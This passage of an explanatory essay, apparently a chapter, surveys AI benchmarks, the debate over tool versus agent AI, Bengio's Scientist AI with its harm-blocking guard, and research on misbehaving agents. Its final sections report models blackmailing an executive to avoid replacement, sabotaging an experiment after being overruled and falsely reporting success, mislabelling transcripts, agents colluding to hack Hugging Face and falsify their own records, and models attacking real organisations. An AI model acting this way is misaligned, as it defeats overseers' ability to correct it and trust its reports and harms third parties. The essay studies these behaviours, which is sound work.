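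ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the benchmark, came out in March 2026 and is interactive. A system has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out the goal, and learn as it goes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded attempts. The models often identified what a single action did but got the game as a whole wrong. They sometimes dropped a correct hypothesis or kept a false one.

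In July, GPT-5.6 scored very high on one test compared with other models but very low compared with people, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, intenex, reports that the scorecard gives GPT-5.6 7.8 percent and that the later GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect result. Part of the improvement came from newer software for connecting the model to the test, with which GPT-5.6 would have scored about 30 percent.

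According to Chollet's theory, developers can prepare a system for any fixed kind of test, so a high score on the third version of his ARC-AGI test does not prove that a system learns as efficiently as a person. But AI systems took six years to reach high scores on the first version, about one year on the second, and less than that on the third. If preparation still explains the scores, developers must now be able to prepare systems for unfamiliar games very quickly, which begins to resemble the efficient learning Chollet was asking for.

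### Proofs, freelance jobs and easy questions

In November 2026 the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis took AI into what the *Nature* article calls the superhuman tier, at least in mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs that month of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently, as Scott Aaronson records in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Marcus had stressed that a gifted mathematician guided the Riemann proof for months. For the invariant subspace problem, however, a model found the argument and researchers confirmed it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the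 blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

None of this would earn a point on the ten-ability scale, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. The scale tests whether machines match a well-educated adult, so it does not measure abilities beyond that level, such as settling open problems.

Paid work is closer to what most people mean by human level. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often judges find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent. If judges compared two equally good freelancers, they would rate the second at least as good as the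 first somewhat more than half the time, or much more if ties were common. A score of 41.3 percent is therefore closer to equality with people than it looks, though still short of it.

Google researchers took the opposite approach in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), which has 544 questions that people find simple, built from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions. Occasional errors could explain the drop, since a system that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets five attempts in a row right about 86 percent of the time. People also make occasional errors, so the fair comparison is with people who face the same repetition.

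AI models sometimes guess when they do not know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. The rate was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In October it was 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates differ from overall error rates because they exclude questions the model answered correctly. For example, a model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest has a rate of 50 percent but is wrong on 20 percent of all questions.

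A year earlier Google's Gemini 3 Pro had guessed 88 percent of the time, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Guessing therefore does not seem to be built into language models, and developers who care about it can greatly reduce it. This weakens the complaint that such systems cannot tell when a question is beyond them, though the complaint still applies to some of the most capable ones.

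### Why one system is both better and worse than people

A person who can solve an open problem in mathematics can usually also read a diagram and remember last week's meeting. An AI system's abilities depend much more on what its makers had to train it with. Mathematics suits training because software can mark every attempt, so a model can practise on far more problems than any person could. Getting on with a new colleague is harder to train because no program can mark how well someone did it.

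Vision is the clearest weakness. It accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning helped far less on visual questions than on text. Khoja and Hiscott describe an intelligence test made of visual patterns on which the leading models of 2025 did worse than most people. When the models got the same patterns as written descriptions, their scores rose by 15 to 40 points, above most people's. An engineer also found that models did much worse on the early ARC puzzles when the grids were larger, even though the logic was the same. Poor vision therefore probably explains some of the models' apparent weakness in abstract reasoning.

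Memory is another gap between models and people. A model can keep a whole program in view while working on it, which no engineer could. But after a month in an office, an ordinary employee knows whose approval to get and which customer needs careful handling. A model with fixed parameters carries over nothing from one day to the next except the notes it can reread.

Models also take shortcuts. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The correct total is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't matter. Several models did much worse on problems with such irrelevant details, perhaps because school problems rarely contain a number that pupils should ignore. Those models are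 now old, but the same thing can happen wherever a pattern in the training material usually gives the right answer. A network trained to recognise skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it, since doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them.

Tests designed for people can hide all this, since they rely on assumptions that may not hold for a machine. A bar exam measures a law graduate fairly well because the examiners can assume that someone who knows the law can also hold a conversation, learn the office routine and read a chart, and that the candidate has not memorised much of the internet.

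Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts another in people but not in AI. In Krakauer's figures, a single factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation in models' scores on four benchmarks between March 2023 and March 2024, more than is usual among people. Both findings can be true because newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, so scores rise together, yet any one model may be far better than people at algebra and worse at reading a map. The single factor's share fell to 64 percent once companies began to release models specialised in reasoning, but that figure comes from only four models, so it may not mean much.

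### Which definitions AI has met

By December 2026 the answer depended on the definition roughly as follows.

| Standard | Met? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for human in typed conversation | Yes | Settled in 2025 |
| Expert-level results in several fields | Yes | Settled, with some dispute over "several" |
| Full marks on the ten-ability scale | Not by GPT-5 | A new scoring, above all of long-term storage |
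| Above the median adult on all ten faculties | Unknown | Private tests that people and machines both take |
| Learns new skills as efficiently as people | Unknown | First attempts at a new kind of test, with no time to prepare |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | No | Results well above equality across many occupations |
| Better than the best scientists at research | Only in parts of mathematics | Major discoveries in fields where no software can check the answer |

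The second-to-last standard comes from OpenAI's charter. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft used a cruder standard, technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. Kahn reports that OpenAI was far from meeting it, and Hendrycks and colleagues object that an iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. Under a revised agreement of October 2025, an expert panel would have to verify any OpenAI announcement that it had reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

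Critics of AI do sometimes change the test after a computer passes it, as they did with chess, but the items still open in the table are hardly new. Employers have always expected ordinary staff to learn on the job, remember what happened last week and know when to ask for help. One experiment could test all of these items together. An AI system and a group of newly hired people would do the same office job for three months, with the same instructions and software, and managers who did not know which was which would judge the work at the end. If the system did as well as the median recruit in most kinds of office, few people would still deny that it had reached human level.

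## Can a highly capable AI be kept a tool?

If engineers could build a highly capable AI that only answered questions and left any action to its users, people could avoid much of the danger from agents by not building them. Users could still misuse such an AI, since the man with the pathogen needed only answers. For a few years the most capable AI systems did little except answer questions, but then the companies that made them trained them to act.

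### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, expected the first AGI to be an agent with a goal, and it wanted to find a safe goal. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this plan extremely dangerous. Even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent people checked the goal and found nothing wrong, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

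Karnofsky's alternative was an AI that works like Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can ask for another. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would most increase some measure of success. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it with its likely effects and the alternatives. If more data would help, the tool lists which data and why. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to deceive anyone, because it is instructed only to work out what would raise the measure, not to raise it. At the vaccine institute, the more contagious strain would have appeared on a screen as a suggestion that somebody could have rejected.

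Yudkowsky replied the same year that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into a safe program. A program can't examine every possible action, so it needs a clever way to search. Even for Rubik's Cube, researchers took about thirty years to establish that twenty moves are always enough. An AI that could outdo people at problems like that would have to invent mathematics and write its own programs while looking for a plan. The tool would therefore have much of what makes an agent powerful.

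Yudkowsky also worried about the tool's report to its user. If the tool proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can check the prediction by reading the sequence. Its designers might then make it prefer plans that people understand and accept, but it would then be choosing words for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that he will certainly die of it soon. He despairs and kills himself, which meets his request because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

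This is a good argument against scoring a report by what happens after someone reads it, but Karnofsky's tool can instead score a plan by its predicted results if someone carries it out, ignoring whether anyone will. Drexler (2019) makes this distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence* but warns that competition may still favour systems whose advice is more appealing than it should be. A company that keeps whichever version of its assistant gets the most approving clicks is already selecting for appeal.

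*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same debate, points out that the best plan may involve the AI itself. When people ask an AI how best to use their resources, the AI is one of those resources, and a very unusual one. It could reasonably advise them to let it act. A person would still have to agree, so whether the AI stays a tool depends on how tempting that person finds the advice.

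### Do agents win?

The independent writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that dropping human approval becomes more tempting as AI gets faster. The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step limits how much anyone gains by speeding up the rest. Suppose a decision takes ten minutes, nine for the analysis and one for a manager's approval. Dropping the approval would save a tenth of the time. If AI then makes the analysis a hundred times faster, it takes 5.4 seconds, and the approval takes up 92 percent of the remaining time. A competitor who drops the approval now decides about twelve times as fast.

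The human manager may also stop contributing anything. When people first played chess with computers as partners, grandmasters chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human chose among moves the program suggested. Gwern writes that from about 2007, the human's mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents are more intelligent, because a system that can act can also choose what to learn from. If organisers can stop a clinical trial early, they often need only a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size needs. Similarly, an AI can choose which examples to study, which part of an image to examine or how long to think. An agent can also do whatever a tool does by only giving answers, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

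That last step is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show how large the difference is. Most of Gwern's examples are also actions only in a weak sense. A program that decides to look again at one corner of a photograph has not changed anything in the world, and Karnofsky could allow a tool to do that. Gathering new data is the exception, because a system that runs its own experiments does act on the world. But a tool could propose each experiment and wait for somebody to run it, which would take longer but would not obviously make the tool less intelligent.

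Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, denied that customers would need a general agent. He expected AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, including the service of developing new services. A superhuman translator, for example, might draw on history, psychology and chemistry, but it would only translate the text it was given and then stop. Separate services could also speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler accepted that competition in markets and war would push people to hand over quick tactical decisions to AI. He thought the pressure to hand over strategic decisions was weak, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people can evaluate the advice they get.

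### How chatbots became agents

A language model fresh from pretraining is close to the kind of tool Karnofsky had in mind. It continues a text and has no goal concerning what the reader does next. To turn it into an agent, developers had to build a program around it and train it in a different way.

The program, usually called a scaffold, is a loop. It gives the model a goal and a list of commands, such as "run this code" or "open this page". The model writes a command as ordinary text. The scaffold executes the command, adds the result to the text and prompts the model to continue. If the goal is to fix a fault in some software, the model might write commands to run the tests, read the error message, edit a line and run the tests again. A programmer can write a simple version in an afternoon. Because calculating and executing are separate steps, as Karnofsky described, anyone can add the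 second to a system that does only the first.

People tried to build agents from language models within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, but the results were poor for years. In 2023 a popular scaffold called AutoGPT let GPT-4 give itself tasks, and it often got stuck in loops. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors fits these early agents well. If nothing corrects a wrong step, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes a fifty-step task only 8 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time finishes it 78 percent of the time.

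Reinforcement learning on whole tasks gave models much of the reliability they had lacked, because a model rewarded for finishing a task learns to notice its errors and keep going. By early 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both offered models that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the pointer, and Anthropic had released its coding agent, Claude Code.

Companies did this because agents sell. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the same explanation and adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its engineers want that. Gwern had made the commercial case using Google Maps, arguing that people really want to be at their destination without driving, rather than to get good directions.

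Gwern's economic forecast has therefore held up well. The claim that agents are also more intelligent than tools has weaker support. OpenAI's o1 outperformed GPT-4o in large part because of reinforcement learning, but it was mainly a system that thought for longer before answering. Its success shows that a system does much better when it can choose its own reasoning steps, and a tool can do that too.

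Karnofsky was right that very capable AI could come as a tool, but he wrongly expected it to mostly stay that way. He had considered that people might release an agent in a race for power. He wrote that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security to stop them. Instead, well-known companies openly sold agents to customers who asked for them, and conventional wisdom changed.

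Drexler's record is also mixed. Companies trained a few general models and used them for nearly everything, including translation, rather than building thousands of narrow services. But those models support his point that broad knowledge does not by itself bring broad ambitions. When asked to translate a page, a model with more knowledge of history than any human translator still stops once the page is translated.

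### Scientist AI

If the market wants agents, a tool has to be both safe and good enough to compete with them. The most detailed design for such a tool comes from Yoshua Bengio's group. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and means of acting on the world. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would act only by giving probabilities.

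It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and rates each by how simple it is and how well it fits. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

Here Y is a possible answer, X is the question and its context, D is the data, and the sum runs over the theories T. Suppose the question is whether a drug will help a patient. The drug has a 90 percent chance of helping under one theory of the disease, which has a probability of 0.7, and a 20 percent chance under a rival theory, which has a probability of 0.3. The answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 percent. Because the system weights every theory by its probability, a serious danger that only the less likely theory predicts still counts.

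Given the data and the starting assumptions, any question has one correct probability. A perfectly trained system would give that probability, so it could not choose an answer for the effects that answer would have. More computing power should bring the system closer to the correct probability, so Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer as it grows, whereas they expect agents to become more dangerous.

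Human writing is a problem for this plan because people write to get things, and a model that imitates them may pick up their aims. The design therefore changes the data so that when a text contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system records only that a certain author wrote it on a certain date. The system treats the truth of the sentence as a separate, hidden fact and assigns it a probability. Both that truth and the author's motives are possible explanations for why the author wrote the sentence. The system is supposed to learn about ambition and deceit as explanations for what people write, without picking them up itself.

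### The 2026 safety argument

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a theorem. Their main requirement is that training never reward the system for what happens after people use its answers. The system may learn to predict the consequences of a forecast, but training must not select a version of it because its forecasts had welcome consequences.

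They then bound the chance that training nevertheless produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all the predictors that could exist before training are sorted into groups with about the same error, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

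R could be tiny because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. For example, a plot might work only if the system wrongly declared thirty separate steps safe. If each of those errors had an independent 50% chance of occurring, all thirty would occur about once in a billion times. According to the argument, C should be modest because nothing in training pushes the system toward those particular errors.

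The multiplication is sound, so the conclusion depends on the two numbers, and nobody has measured either for a real system. The theorem assumes that C has a limit, and the paper argues that the limit is low. A critic who thinks that any very capable network develops some kind of planning will deny this, since one hidden planner could produce all thirty errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a planner would have to appear in the system's stated explanations or cause errors that training penalises. They acknowledge that beliefs the system cannot put into words might escape this check.

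By design, the argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The paper sets out what converting texts into "someone wrote this" must achieve but gives no finished method for the conversion. The ban on rewarding consequences rules out some of the training that has made recent models so capable, so it is uncertain whether a Scientist AI could keep up with them.

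The tool's main near-term job would be to guard other AI systems, and it would have to keep up with them to do that. The guard estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without an agent's proposed action. It blocks the action if the difference, measured in log-odds, exceeds a limit. If the action would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a guard with a limit of 1 would block it. According to the 2025 paper, the guard must be at least as capable as the agent it watches, or the agent may find a way round it. At the vaccine institute, a guard that knew less virology than the system ordering the strain might let the order through.

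Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build these systems. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and has since received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). This is a lot for a non-profit and makes LawZero the best-funded attempt to build a non-agentic AI, but it is very little compared with what the leading companies spend. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the theorem's assumptions. It also says that current research includes "agentic extensions" of the predictor, which suggests that LawZero expects people to want the system to act.

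Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Scientist AI could easily be turned into an agent. A user could ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, do it, report the result and ask again. The same loop turned chatbots into agents. They say that preventing this will take laws and treaties as well as engineering.

### Aguirre's proposal to ban the combination

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, approaches the question through law. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger lies in systems that are strong in all three. He considers a system manageable if it is strong in no more than two. A self-driving car is autonomous and good at its job but can do nothing else. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person but never acts on its own. A chatbot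 may be general and intelligent but still wait for questions.

Under his plan, a system would face stricter rules the more of the three properties it had. Makers of systems with all three would be liable for any harm, even if nobody had been careless. Governments would also cap computing power at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one, until countries agreed to raise the caps.

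The caps on computation matter so much because autonomy is difficult to regulate directly. An inspector can find no autonomy in a general, intelligent model, and its owner can add it the next day with a scaffold. Large collections of chips are much easier to find. But better training methods keep lowering the amount of computation that a given ability requires, so a fixed cap would allow more capable systems every year. The plan would also be harder to adopt now than when Aguirre wrote it, because the leading companies earn money from agents that are general, increasingly autonomous and, at some work, better than most professionals. A ban today could take away products that people rely on, whereas in 2025 it would mostly have stopped something from being built.

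### Who should decide?

Drexler's prediction about strategic decisions became a matter of public dispute in November 2026. On November 25, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

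Anthropic answered that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

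Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, whose passenger picks the destination, but it becomes less clear as tasks get longer. If someone asks an AI to keep a hospital within its budget, the AI will have to decide which patients wait as part of that task. People can hand over such decisions without ever voting to do so. Drexler was optimistic because people can evaluate strategic advice, but they can do this only while they understand the advice well enough to reject it.

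Wang and Altman did not promise to build only tools, and their companies develop agents, as Anthropic does. "Humans in charge" can mean that a person approves every step or that a person could in theory object. Waiting for approval at every step limits how much AI can speed up the work (Amdahl's law), which pushes companies toward the second arrangement. None of the three men has proposed giving up the extra speed.

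### Evidence that would settle it

Comparing an agent with a tool on hard research would be more informative than further argument. Researchers have begun to test agents by giving them the central question of an unpublished paper and asking its authors to grade the result. Two teams of scientists could be given such a question. One would hand it to the best available agent, and the other would use a system that only explains, predicts and suggests experiments, which the scientists would run themselves. Both teams would get the same computing budget, and the paper's authors would grade the results without knowing which team produced them.

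If the second team did as well across many questions, Gwern's claim that agents are more intelligent would look weak. The case for a law like Aguirre's would also be much stronger, because little would be lost by keeping AI a tool. If the agents did far better, keeping AI a tool would mean giving up discoveries, perhaps including medicines, and few governments would do that alone.

A separate test would have to show that the predictor has no goals. Experimenters could adapt an example from the 2026 paper, in which a counter moves one step left or right at a time and the system's published forecast influences the direction. A system that preferred some number would skew its forecasts to push the counter right when it was below that number and left when it was above. Over thousands of runs, the counter would cluster around that number. If the system has no preference, the counter should wander,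 but a capable enough system might recognise the test and hide its preference.

The comparison would also have to include time. If the scientists with the tool took six months to do work that the agent finished in six weeks, a company in a race would still buy the agent, even though the tool had matched its intelligence.

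## Do present systems pursue ends nobody gave them?

Companies now sell AI agents, so people can study how agents behave instead of arguing about how they would. An AI system may do something forbidden to finish a job somebody gave it, as at the vaccine institute, or it may pursue an end of its own, such as staying in operation. These two kinds of misbehaviour are easy to confuse, and either could lead people to lose control of AI systems. Developers can hope to fix the first kind by changing how they set and score tasks, but the second would be harder to find and closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

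### Blackmail in a staged office

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional office. Each model plays an email assistant that can read all of a firm's mail and send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions are to serve American interests. Nobody suggests blackmail, but the assistant then reads that the firm is taking a more global direction, that an executive named Kyle will replace the assistant that afternoon with a system that has opposite goals, and that Kyle is having an affair.

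Anthropic also removed each source of conflict in turn. In one variant the model has no assigned goal, and its replacement has the same priorities and simply works better. In another the model's job is safe, but it has a chance to leak defence plans to a rival firm that shares its goal. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model, with these results for six of them:

| Model | Blackmail: assigned goal and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: assigned goal only |
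|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

When Anthropic removed both the goal conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked the plans once.

The middle column matters most here because replacing the model would not have frustrated any goal it had been given. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing in this condition, so it seems to have treated survival as a means to its goal, much as the off-switch calculation predicts. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86 percent of runs, and it is unclear why. Models sometimes wrote that self-preservation was critical, but in other runs they wrote that losing them would hurt the company, or that they doubted the new system really had the same priorities. Anthropic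 suspects a mixture of causes.

The scenario is highly artificial. Anthropic rewrote it repeatedly to make two of its own models misbehave, and removed the ethical alternatives. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive could not be reached, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Models generally preferred an ethical option when they had one. The 96 percent blackmail rate therefore does not predict how models would behave in real offices, but it does show that the safety training of the time had not taught these models to refuse blackmail in every situation. An explicit order not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's rate only from 96 to 37 percent.

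To check whether the models were just playing a part in an obvious story, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide first whether it was being tested. It blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test, the opposite of what play-acting would suggest. Because the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusion, the two groups may have differed in other ways. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, cite a more direct experiment on the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never blackmailed in the original scene. When researchers suppressed the activity inside the model that represents awareness of a test, its blackmail rate rose to about 7 percent. A model may therefore do well on a familiar test partly because it recognises the test.

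### Sabotage and false labels in 2026

Anthropic reports that its newer models blackmail far less, so Lynch and colleagues looked for other faults. In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company. It objects to an experiment that it thinks would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent, but the project's leader overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. In one run it made the experiment do nothing, reported success, and admitted this only after the leader asked pointed questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though each openly stopped or altered the experiment without permission at least twice.

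A second experiment is simpler and better controlled. A Claude model reads transcripts in which another Claude refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help maintain a system for surveilling citizens. The first model has to label whether the other followed the order, and the right answer is always no. Lynch and colleagues varied one sentence in what the first model was told, the sentence describing how the company would use the label.

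Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74 percent of the time when that sentence implied that an honest label would train future models out of such refusals, and 3 percent of the time when an honest label would protect the refusals. When offered a way to decline, it still gave the wrong label in 17 percent of cases where honesty would count against refusal. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, but the comparison isn't fair because the transcripts concerned values that Claude models are especially inclined to defend.

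Since the transcripts and the right answers stayed the same, the stated consequence must have changed the labels. Nobody had asked the model to protect other models' refusals, though Anthropic does want Claude to refuse some harmful requests. The model was therefore acting on a value its makers largely share, unlike the goals in the usual stories about misalignment, which no sane person would choose. But it put that value above telling them the truth, and they would have used its labels to train the next model. Lynch and colleagues point out that if a research agent sabotaged an experiment it objected to, and the model checking its work shared the objection, the people in charge might never find out.

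Other behaviour shows no consistent purpose. In a scenario where a company founder hides a $35,000 payment to himself, GPT-5.5 tampered with the records for him in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, after he told it to stop, it warned his investors from his laptop.

### Bad motives or no motives

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people do not want, repeats the mistakes of 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Many people were convinced that those attempts had succeeded by striking moments such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" near a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues complain that research on scheming also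 relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and too readily describes AI in human terms.

The criticism applies well to the quotations that made these studies famous. A model's sentence about self-preservation comes from a single run and may not describe what produced the behaviour. The criticism applies less well to the numbers. The office study had a control condition, and the labelling experiment, which came a year after the criticism, changed only one sentence. The lack of theory remains a problem, since nothing in the office study would have let a reader predict that removing the assigned goal would stop the behaviour completely in GPT-4.1 and hardly at all in Claude Opus 4.

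*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines whether a model's failures point in a consistent direction, without guessing at motives. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 100. A model that always answers 120 has a consistent error, or bias. A model that answers 80 and 120 equally often is right on average, so all of its error is variance. The paper defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. If a model gives 100 half the time and 140 the other half, its average is 120, so bias contributes 20² = 400 to the squared error and variance contributes another 400, making the model 50 percent incoherent.

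In every task and leading model tested, failures became more incoherent the longer the model spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent. This fits poorly with the expectation that a more capable system would pursue a wrong goal more steadily.

But this measure rates rare misbehavior as incoherent, however carefully it is planned. If the office test is scored as 1 for blackmail and 0 for anything else, a model that blackmails in a share *p* of runs has a total squared error of *p*, of which bias accounts for *p*². Incoherence is the share of the error not due to bias, or 1 − *p*. Claude Opus 4 would be 4 percent incoherent and GPT-4o 85 percent, even if GPT-4o planned its rarer threats just as carefully. A system that skillfully betrayed its owners once in a thousand runs would be 99.9 percent incoherent.

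### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of security tests called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, and its instructions forbade any other method. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation.

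Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, use messages and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 agents, many of them stuck on impossible tasks, found a way to communicate. Over five days the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, assigned each other work, and argued about who was in charge of what. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the attackers obtained private records and code.

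The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task, but they expected the scoring software to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to evade this transcript check, which did not exist.

The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90 percent of those active on the message board at the time joined it. At least a fifth showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent managed it in small trials. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But an agent that learns to falsify its record for one reason could do so for another.

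OpenAI set the goal, and the agents chose forbidden means of pursuing it. Nothing here suggests that they wanted to survive or to rule. This description explains less well why they helped one another. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that the others could learn from the results, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. One researcher noted that OpenAI's agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been applying a useful habit where it was not appropriate.

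The investigation left much unknown. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse. They had no access to the unreleased research model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators also had to rely on to read most of the transcripts.

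### The cases at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into the systems of real organisations. The testers had asked Claude to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers and told it that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected to the internet.

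Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and continued after recognising that it was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, while maintaining that it was in a simulation. An unreleased model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. In July, Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models arguably had good reason to think that nothing was real.

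Anthropic revised its view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which adds a fourth case. It restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the history were much more likely to conclude that the internet was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and faulted it for biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goal beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to escape oversight.

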